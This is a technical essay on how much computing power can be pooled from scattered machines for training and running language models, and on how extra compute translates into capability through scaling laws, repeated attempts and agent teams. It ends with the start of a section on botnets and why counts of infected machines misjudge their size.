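A company can use the same methods to join its own data centres. Microsoft, Google and others are building gigawatt-scale sites with fast connections between them, and Epoch AI has examined how ten such sites could share a training run that needs 10 gigawatts. The main advantage is that the company doesn't need to find all that electricity in one place. Most of the chips would be new, so this is mainly a way to use a growing supply of hardware rather than recover idle machines.

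Such a network has far fewer participants than one made up of home computers, and the owner can trust them all. The owner can also pay for faster connections. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model needed 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 34. A company could install a private link of that speed between two sites, but home connections are slower.

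For such companies, DiLoCo may be more useful for coping with failures than for saving bandwidth. In the original version, every replica must wait for the slowest. Douillard and colleagues developed Decoupled DiLoCo, in which a central program collects fragments of the weights from whichever replicas are ready and sends back the combined version. It can wait briefly for slower replicas when there is time to spare. If a group of chips fails, the others keep training, and the failed group catches up later.

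The researchers simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. With eight replicas, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure, so the same hardware did about 1.5 times as much useful work. When they actually trained a 5-billion-parameter model with these simulated interruptions, the two methods produced almost identical scores.

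The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Meta's Llama 3 run had only about one interruption per chip every six years. At that rate, a real cluster of 1.2 million chips would have failures about as often as a simulated one of 200,000. The nearest simulated cases are 150,000 chips, where Decoupled DiLoCo raised useful time from 88% to 98%, and 300,000, where it raised it from 80% to 96%. Decoupled DiLoCo would therefore multiply the real cluster's useful time by only 1.1 to 1.2.

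The method also makes it easier to borrow idle chips. In one test, four replicas ran throughout the training and up to twelve more joined when spare chips became available, as they might at night. With one extra replica, training time fell by 10%. Ordinary training became 7% slower, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took longer than the extra computing saved. With twelve extra replicas, the time fell by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training. (Decoupled DiLoCo's savings equal the theoretical maximum in every case, which suggests that the researchers calculated the times under ideal conditions.)

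Older chips can contribute too. In a test that combined two generations of Google's AI chips, the slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, even before artificial delays were added. If the system had waited for every replica, the chips would have done useful work only 84% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo kept all of them busy, and the model was not noticeably worse as long as the central program waited briefly for slower replicas. Without that wait, the average score on text tests fell from 54.4% to 51.4%.

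None of these models had more than 9 billion parameters, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, compared with a million in the simulation. The results show that a company could use scattered chips more fully, but they don't yet show that the method works for a frontier model.

### The distance to frontier runs

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised training runs up to the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Their compute had grown 20-fold annually for years but was still only a thousandth of that used in frontier runs.

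The runs reported in 2026 do not continue this trend. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared in 2024, so growth between them was at most eightfold a year. Pluralis-8B used only half as much as INTELLECT-1, though it was meant to show that consumer machines could take part. To stay on the 20-fold trend, a decentralised run would need to use roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, over 20 times as much as Covenant-72B.

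Covenant AI's network also seems to be smaller than Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s suggests. In each round of 21 minutes and 10 seconds, an average of 16.9 participants each processed 11.8 million tokens. That is 157,000 tokens per second, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a model of this size, which about 170 H100s could deliver at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's figure is 13 times higher. Even 160 B200s running at their full 16-bit speed could not reach it, so it probably does not describe this run. At the lower speed, the network has more room to grow by adding machines, but it is also over 4,000 times slower than the frontier data centre Epoch AI compares it with.

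Bandwidth does not seem to be the main obstacle to larger runs. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of similar age and training compute, so its slow connections had not made it much worse. Epoch AI also calculated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, and Covenant-72B has since come close to that size. Training a model eight times as large on eight times as much data would take 64 times the compute, but Covenant-72B used about the same number of tokens as INTELLECT-1. Processing eight times as many tokens on the same machines would have taken almost two years.

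Epoch AI's forecast that decentralised runs could catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years therefore depends on recruiting machines much faster than Covenant AI did. If decentralised runs grew eightfold a year and frontier runs fivefold, closing a thousandfold gap would take about 15 years.

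## Running models on scattered machines

Running a finished model requires far less communication than training one. If the model fits on one machine, each machine can run its own copy and answer its own requests, and the network carries only the requests and answers. Total output therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of machines. If the model is too large for one machine, several machines have to split its layers between them, and every token has to pass through every one of those machines.

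### Why memory speed limits generation

When a chip writes for a single user, reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Memory speed therefore puts an upper bound on the speed of a single sequence (one text in progress):

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token.

If a graphics card reads 1 terabyte per second from its memory and must read all 8 gigabytes of a model's weights for each token, it can generate at most 1,000/8 = 125 tokens per second. Storing each weight in half as many bits would double this limit, but doubling the card's arithmetic speed would not change it.

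Total output can be much higher, because the chip can use each weight it reads for many sequences at once. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with more memory, can perform about 214 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per sequence, or one operation per byte, so the chip could serve roughly 214 sequences at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

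With eight sequences or fewer, the main calculations ran at 6.5% to 12.7% of the H100's peak processing rate, compared with 73% to 97% when the chip processed new prompts. Even the low figures overstate the useful work, because the H100's circuits process rows of numbers in blocks of 64, and eight sequences fill only an eighth of a block.

A chip often runs out of memory before it reaches 214 sequences. Each sequence needs a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the chip does not have to recalculate them. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the cache takes up 256 kilobytes per token, or half a gigabyte for a text of 2,000 tokens. An 80-gigabyte H100 that holds this model at 16 bits has room for the caches of about 30 such texts.

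### Splitting a model across machines

Suppose ten machines each hold a tenth of a model's layers, and data takes 50 milliseconds to travel from each machine to the next and from the last back to the first. Every token then spends 10 × 50 = 500 milliseconds on the network. A single sequence gets at most 2 tokens per second, however fast the machines are, because the model cannot start a token before it has finished the previous one.

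The machines can work on other sequences in the meantime. If each machine needs 10 milliseconds to run its layers for a group of 16 sequences, a token takes 10 × (10 + 50) = 600 milliseconds, and each user receives 1.7 tokens per second. But every machine can start a new group every 10 milliseconds, so 60 groups can be in progress at once, producing a total of 1,600 tokens per second.

Home machines would struggle to reach that total of about 1,600 tokens per second. With Qwen3-32B and 960 sequences of 2,000 tokens each, the caches would take up about 50 gigabytes on each machine. The model represents each token with 5,120 16-bit numbers, or 10 kilobytes, so each connection would have to carry 131 megabits per second. A typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would limit the total to about 730 tokens per second.

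Adding scattered machines therefore makes it easier to run more copies of a model than to run one copy faster. If 12 machines can each hold a third of the model, they should run four copies on three machines each rather than one copy across all 12. At 50 milliseconds per connection, each token then spends 150 milliseconds on the network instead of 600. The scheduling software in *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule. It looks for the fewest machines per copy and the most copies, then gives faster machines more layers. Tong and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-32B on seven consumer graphics cards about 10 milliseconds apart. In the test with the largest gain, it served 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an older system. The average gain was 1.58-fold.

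Using fewer machines can raise total output. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which moving the caches to the computers' main memory let a 30-billion-parameter model run on two cards instead of three. Over 20-megabit-per-second connections, the two cards produced 22% more tokens than the three had.

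Speculative decoding reduces the number of trips through the chain. A small model on the user's machine guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps those that match what it would have written, up to the first mistake. The drawback is that each connection has to carry data for every guess, including the wrong ones. If computing time is negligible, the formula that Chen and colleagues derive simplifies to a minimum bandwidth of

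S = B(N − a)D / ((a − 1)t),

where B is the number of sequences sent together, N the number of guesses sent for each, a the average number of tokens gained per pass, D the data per token and t the delay per connection. With 11 guesses, 4 tokens gained, 13 kilobytes per token and a delay of 50 milliseconds, speculative decoding pays off above 5 megabits per second for one sequence. For 32 sequences, it needs 155 megabits per second.

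In measurements with 32 sequences, speculative decoding raised output by 12.5% on a data-centre network and by 1% at 500 megabits per second, but lowered it by a fifth at 250 megabits per second. Speculative decoding is mainly a way to speed up the answer for a single user.

### Measured speeds

The best-known early system for sharing a model over the internet is Petals. *Petals* (2022) describes how the user's computer finds a chain of volunteers' machines that together hold all the layers. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) reports a test on 14 servers in Europe and North America with BLOOM, an open model of 176 billion parameters. A user received 0.83 tokens per second, or one every 1.2 seconds. That is slow, but a single graphics card that had to reload the weights from main memory for every token would take at least 5.5 seconds per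 token.

Petals also shows how much total output depends on having many users. On ten graphics cards with a fast network, one user received 1.65 tokens per second. Ten users received 1.17 each, so the same cards produced about seven times as many tokens per second in total. With bandwidth limited to 100 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, each of the ten users received only 0.34.

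When a volunteer's machine leaves, its part of the cache is lost. Petals keeps a copy of everything the user's computer sent to each machine, so a replacement can rebuild the cache. In a test with a smaller BLOOM model, where one in every 1,000 transfers failed, Petals generated 1,024-token texts at 7.8 tokens per second, whereas starting again after each failure cut the speed to 0.5.

Newer systems are faster, partly because they run smaller models. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, 2026) used ordinary Intel PCs without separate graphics cards. The table compares its results with those of Petals and of Chen and colleagues.

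| Test | Model | Machines and connection | Tokens per second for each user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 | 0.83 (one user) |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 graphics cards, 20 megabits per second | 2.1 | 67 (32 sequences) |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 graphics cards in California, New Jersey and Canada | 3.4 | 108 (32 sequences) |
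| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 4 PCs, messages through a relay server | 5.4 | 5.4 (one user) |
| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 PCs on office Wi-Fi | 21.6 | 64.7 (three users) |

None of the four PCs could have held the 70-billion-parameter model alone, since its weights take up about 36 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Without speculative decoding, the PCs generated 1.74 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, with a small model guessing ten tokens at a time, tripled this to 5.42. Guessing 15 was slower because the small model spent too long on guesses that turned out wrong. Adding a second user raised total output only to 6.4 tokens per second, even with a more powerful PC at the head of the chain.

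In one case, sending less data made generation about eight times as fast. At first, the last machine in the chain returned a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary, about half a megabyte for every token generated. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam changed it to return only the best token and its probability, which take up 8 bytes. This raised the speed of two PCs running the 8-billion-parameter model over the relay server from 2.8 to 22.9 tokens per second.

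Compressing the data passed between a model's layers can damage its answers. When Chen and colleagues used simple rounding to 8 bits, the model answered a question about the capital of France with a list of four cities. They instead used lossless compression, which made each transfer a quarter smaller. Combined with overlapping transfers and computation, this raised throughput by 76% at 20 megabits per second.

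The 8-billion-parameter model would have fitted on each PC, and running separate copies would probably have been better than sharing one. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam emphasise that two PCs sharing the model served two users at a total of 44 tokens per second, 1.79 times what one PC achieved for one user. But a single PC with the whole model and speculative decoding averaged 30 tokens per second. Two such PCs, each with its own copy, would have produced about 60 without a network between them.

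### Which machines can hold large open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people have a machine that can hold the largest ones. Leading open models, such as Kimi K2.6, have reached a trillion parameters. The table shows what different models need at 4 bits per weight, assuming a home graphics card has 20 of its 24 gigabytes free for weights and an H100 has 70 of its 80. The last column gives the upper limit for one sequence if each home card is in a different place and every connection takes 50 milliseconds.

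| Model | Weights | Home cards | H100s | Tokens per second across homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 GB | 1 | 1 | No network limit |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | 1 | 1 | No network limit |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35 GB | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 336 GB | 17 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 500 GB | 25 | 8 | 0.8 |

A standard server with eight H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model and run it across GPUs connected by fast internal links. Home users would need 25 cards for each copy, and a user would wait over a second for each token unless speculative decoding reduced the delay. For models of this size, idle servers in data centres are much more useful than idle home computers. Models with up to about 32 billion parameters suit home cards well, because each card can run a copy by itself.

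Sparse models take up a lot of memory, but the machine reads only part of it for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. At 16 bits, a machine needs 60 gigabytes to hold the model but reads only about 6 gigabytes per token. With a memory bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second, the upper bound is 167 tokens per second, compared with 17 for a dense model of the same size. The advantage shrinks when the machine serves many sequences at once, because they use different experts and the chip reads most of the weights anyway.

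### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. For example, the model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answers. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely.

This suits scattered machines because writing the attempts takes most of the computing time, and each attempt is independent of the others. Machines that pretrain a model over the internet have to exchange gradients, but machines that write attempts only have to download new weights from time to time and send back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 kilobytes.

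*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this approach for a 32-billion-parameter model of the same name. Contributors' machines wrote and scored the attempts, while a central group of trusted machines updated the weights. Epoch AI counts over 800 contributing machines and reports that they used four times as much compute as the training machines.

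If a developer did all this work on its own cluster, writing the attempts would take 80% of the compute. Moving that job to outside machines would let the cluster make up to five times as many updates in the same time, provided the outside machines kept up. The limit is five because the cluster would still have to do the other 20% of the work, as in Amdahl's law. The developer could use still more outside machines by having them write more attempts for each update.

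At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 64 gigabytes, so a contributor with a connection of 500 megabits per second needs 17 minutes to download each new version. Relay servers passed on the weights in pieces, so contributors could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. Meanwhile, contributors kept writing attempts with the old weights. Epoch AI says that attempts in this kind of training often come from a version two to five updates old. Prime Intellect's system usually rejected attempts from versions that were too old.

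Prime Intellect also had to check whether contributors had really run the model. Their machines recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed them by about 1%. A trusted machine could then recalculate these values up to 100 times faster than the contributor's machine had generated the text, because it could process all the finished tokens at once. This takes far less computing than running every job twice, which halved SETI@home's output. The software also chose each contributor's problems, so nobody could pick only easy ones.

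The check excluded some home machines. It detected models whose weights had been rounded to fewer bits, so contributors could not shrink the model to fit on one 24-gigabyte card. They could use consumer cards, but each copy of the model needed several.

The training method compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same score. Prime Intellect discarded these groups and had contributors generate more attempts, which increased the share of work that scattered machines could do. The fourfold figure therefore includes attempts that were never used in training.

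Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, the model its training started from. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI still considered INTELLECT-2's training the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, with a similar method on a larger scale, but in a centralised setting.

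## How much capability extra compute buys

A developer with more computing power can train a larger model on more data, let a trained model attempt the same problem many times, or run many agents at once. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, often with tools such as a web browser.) Returns diminish in all three cases, but the rate depends on the task.

### Training larger models

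A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (N and A have other meanings in the identity for effective compute.) E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which more compute can lower.

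Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to trade model size against data. At the best split, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost data would cost, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms therefore shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. If N grows as C^a and D as C^(1−a), then αa = β(1 − a), which gives a = β/(α + β). The reducible loss falls in proportion to

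C^−(αβ/(α + β)).

With the refitted exponents, αβ/(α + β) is 0.178. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.178 = 0.884, a fall of 11.6%. Hoffmann and colleagues' own exponents give 10.2%, and a separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives 11.5%. (The exponent of 0.048 in the DiLoCo experiments was smaller because it described the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove.)

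The table applies the refitted exponent to gains from earlier sections, assuming that all the extra compute goes into one training run and that the developer can find enough additional data.

| Gain | Multiple of compute | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating failures, slow machines and uneven work | 1.24 | 4% |
| Moving all of OpenAI's customer compute to R&D | 2 | 12% |
| Better use of the 100 machines in the worked example | 3.7 | 21% |
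| OpenAI acquiring every AI chip on earth | 11 | 35% |
| Needed to halve the reducible loss | 49 | 50% |

The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage than its reducible part. By the formula, the best use of 10²⁴ FLOP is to train a model with about 96 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.96, of which 0.14 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss to 1.91. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token then rises from 14.1% to 14.8%, while a perfect model would reach 16.2%.

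### From loss to skills

Such small changes in loss can greatly change what a model can do. If a task takes 50 steps and a model must get every one right, raising its accuracy per step from 95% to 97% raises its chance of completing the task from 8% to 22%. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall because a model has learned more place names while its arithmetic stays the same. Developers then train the model further for particular uses, which changes its skills again.

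Skills may be easier to predict directly from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) relates a model's pretraining compute to the best score developers can reach with it on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. This best score follows an S-shaped curve as compute is multiplied. On such a curve, successive tenfold increases in compute might raise a score from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, 88% and 98%. The curve stayed fairly stable over time for four of the six benchmarks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also found that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute.

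*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the shape of such a curve depends partly on how the difficulty of the test questions varies, which benchmark designers rarely plan. A test score also cannot exceed 100%, whereas the length of the tasks a model can complete has no such limit. Extra compute may therefore appear to add very little capability on one measure and a lot on the other.

Better methods can easily outweigh a severalfold difference in compute. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, but used around a fifth of the training compute. A developer that multiplied its compute by five by using its machines better could still only match a rival with a better training recipe.

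### Repeated attempts

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 5% and k = 50, this is 92%.

Someone still has to find the one good answer among the fifty. A program can do this for a formal proof or for code with thorough tests, but hardly for a business plan. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. A single attempt then has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote among thousands of attempts will almost certainly pick the wrong answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) concludes that such votes settle within a few dozen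 attempts and that further attempts use more compute without improving the result.

A checker that makes mistakes also limits the gain. If 5% of attempts are right and the checker accepts all of them, but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 51% of accepted answers are right. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't improve this percentage. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong attempts, 84% of accepted answers would be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites research on programming problems in which tests let wrong solutions through, so the best number of attempts was often small.

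Attempts by one model are also correlated, because they all come from the same weights. A model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the rest. Its average chance is 5%, but 50 attempts at each problem would solve only about 50% of the set, rather than the 92% expected if every attempt had an independent 5% chance. The correlation between two attempts at the same problem is only about 0.05 across the whole set, so even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the number of problems that repeated attempts solve.

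Bay and Yearick report that attempts at any single problem are almost independent, and that the shortfall arises because some problems are harder than others. The formula is therefore an upper bound when p is an average over many problems.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. A model from 2024 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every problem had been equally hard, five attempts would have been enough to reach 56%. Still, the 56% result beat the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result of any system.

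Bay and Yearick show that, for a common family of difficulty distributions, the share of problems left unsolved eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts. With an exponent of 0.5 and an average success rate of 5%, about 40% of problems remain unsolved after 50 attempts and 13% after 500. In this example, ten times the compute removes two thirds of the remaining failures, if a reliable checker exists.

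### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a task or exchange ideas. The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their results.
- In a centralised team, a manager assigns the work and checks it.
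- Members of a decentralised team discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has a manager and also lets members talk among themselves.

The teams had up to four agents and used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025. The table shows how performance changed on each type of task.

| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a team, worst to best structure |
|---|---|---|
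| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative. For example, the best financial team raised success from 35% to 63%. Its members could study company filings, news and operations separately before the manager combined their findings. In Minecraft, making an object often took only a few actions, each depending on the one before. One centralised team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost instantly.

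Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all tasks and team structures. They tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination still took effort. This threshold is rough because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results.

Kim and colleagues gave both sides the same total limit on reasoning steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Some of the teams' gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra compute. Their losses in planning are more striking because they occurred despite the extra tokens.

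In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same total number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39% correctly on average, compared with 34% to 38% for four kinds of team. Teams did better only with the smallest budget, 100 tokens, which was too few for either a single agent or a team to reason properly.

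Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. An agent's message to another agent is a function of what the first agent knows, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than that agent already had. Splitting one line of reasoning among several agents can therefore lose information but not add any. However, the argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Models often overlook details in long texts, and in those cases a team that divides the reading may do as well as a single agent.

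Many reported successes of agent teams disappear in a fairer comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 cases where a team beat one agent's single attempt and the study had also given one agent several attempts. In 53 of those cases, the team did no better than the agent with several attempts. In one study, five agents debated their answers, which raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 71.5%, but a simple vote among the same agents before the debate gave 74.7% and used less compute.

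*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) reports that a team with two to three times the compute only matched a single agent's success rate of 73.9%. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports that its teams' completion rate on a set of long programming tasks was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the comparison agents. Unless both sides had equal budgets, extra compute could explain part of that gain.

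Larger teams are not reliably better either. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), three agents beat five with one model, and five eventually beat seven with another. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the time saved depended on how the main agent divided the work, and that running more agents at once did not by itself save time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares the problems of agent teams with those of ordinary computer networks, where machines also wait for slower ones, make conflicting changes and spend time exchanging messages.

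### A hundred agents on one problem

The best evidence for teams comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up programs and writing formal proofs. The agents all ran the same open model with 27 billion parameters, and a program scored every solution. The agents worked either alone or in ten teams of ten, and on four tasks they also worked as one team of 100. Team members had no assigned roles and shared their findings on a forum.

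Wang and colleagues compared ways of organizing 100 agents, scoring each by its best solution. Ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents and did better on ten of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks that included this comparison.

A simple model explains most of this. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n attempts is

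μ + σa_n,

where a_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Separate agents benefit from many draws, but their mean is low. One big team gets only a single draw.

On a task of classifying data in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best score among 100 single agents is 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should reach 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. The model therefore predicts a 13% gain from using teams, and the measured gain was 17%. It correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks, but it was unreliable where many attempts failed completely or reached the maximum score.

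Returns diminished quickly for separate agents. The first 20 produced 60% to 94% of the improvement from about 100. Going from 10 to 20 agents raised the score by about 6% for separate agents and 13% for teams. Giving each agent more time helped even less, raising the average score on the network task only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, which takes the same compute as one agent working for twelve, scored 5.4 points more than one agent did in six hours.

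### Where ten times the compute helps more

The table shows what ten times the compute could achieve on two tasks that both start with about a 13% chance of success. The first is a search whose results take little compute to check. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the original compute allows 14 attempts. The second is a chain of 100 dependent decisions. An agent gets each one right 98% of the time and fails if any is wrong.

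| Use of the extra compute | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Search: 140 attempts with a reliable checker | 76% |
| Chain: ten complete runs, one picked at random | 13% |
| Chain: nine votes on each decision, half the errors systematic | 37% |
| Chain: nine votes on each decision, all errors random | over 99% |
| Chain: ten complete runs with a reliable checker at the end | 76% |

The search is the safer use of the compute because it needs only the checker it already has. In the chain, voting removes random errors but not systematic ones, which most copies of the model make in the same situation. If half the errors are systematic, 1% of the decisions still go wrong, and the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. None of these methods finishes the chain sooner, because each decision has to wait for the one before it (the serial work in Amdahl's law).

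Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs, by voting on each of more than a million moves. But the puzzle's rules are fixed, and every move is a small, clearly defined problem. Teams did much worse than a single agent on Kim and colleagues' planning tasks, which were also sequential.

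If the final result can be checked reliably, the chain becomes a search, with the same 76% chance of success. This works for a long proof, which a computer can check in full and an agent can restart any number of times, but not for a negotiation or a medical treatment, where a failed attempt changes the situation for the next one.

### A more capable collective, or more of the same?

A group of copies might be able to do things that no single copy can. Using the same compute, Wang and colleagues' teams scored higher on average than the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. The difference was largest where single agents rarely succeeded. On the formal proof, a single agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100 and the best of 100 single agents reached 19.0, while the best of ten teams reached 54.8. The agents in a team tried different approaches, labelled them as successes or failures,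 and built on one another's results.

Teams of this small model also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks at the same price. This suggests many copies can sometimes make up for a weaker model. But the teams and Sol may not have used the same amount of compute, because Wang and colleagues priced their own model by chip time and OpenAI's by its charge per token, which presumably includes a profit.

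However, copies share knowledge and blind spots. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, a thousand separate attempts will not solve it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams this number has a ceiling, beyond which more agents only repeat what others have found.

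Copies also imitate one another. In one team studied by Wang and colleagues, six of the eight members resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads good ideas quickly, but it can also stop a large team from exploring alternatives. Teams with a manager did worse than both ordinary teams and separate agents on the three tasks for which Wang and colleagues report the comparison.

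I think the two sides disagree less than it seems, because they consider different kinds of tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer if all agents start with the same evidence and get no outside feedback, as in a debate over an exam question. Wang and colleagues' agents could run experiments and see their scores, so each one learned something the others did not know. With such feedback, copies can become more capable as a group, because they gather knowledge faster than one agent could and share it.

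However, agents with different evidence can still fail to combine it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a four-choice question among agents, they scored worse than random guessing after a debate, even though they had the information between them.

It is also too early to say how large a team can usefully get. Teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks, but Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size. At those two sizes, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so agents could easily miss earlier discoveries. A better way of sharing results might let larger teams continue to improve.

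## Taking computing power without permission

Software can also raise N by running on machines whose owners never agreed to it. Criminals first used infected computers to send spam and steal passwords, then to mine cryptocurrency, and they now also run expensive AI models on other people's accounts. News reports of these crimes often give the number of infected computers or the amount charged to victims, but neither figure measures computing power.

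### Why counts of infected machines mislead

A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by one person or group. Researchers often estimate its size by counting the internet addresses from which the computers make contact. Internet providers regularly reassign addresses, so one computer can appear under several of them, which makes the botnet look too large. The botnet can also look too small, because all the computers in an office may share a single address. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) notes both effects and cites earlier research in which reassignment began to distort the counts after about 24 hours.

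Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, allows a direct comparison, because each infected computer also sent an identifier based mainly on its hard disk. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, describe how they took control of it for ten days in early 2009. During that time, 1,247,642 addresses contacted their server, but these belonged to only 182,800 infected machines. (The researchers had already excluded 114 machines that seemed to belong to people studying the botnet.)

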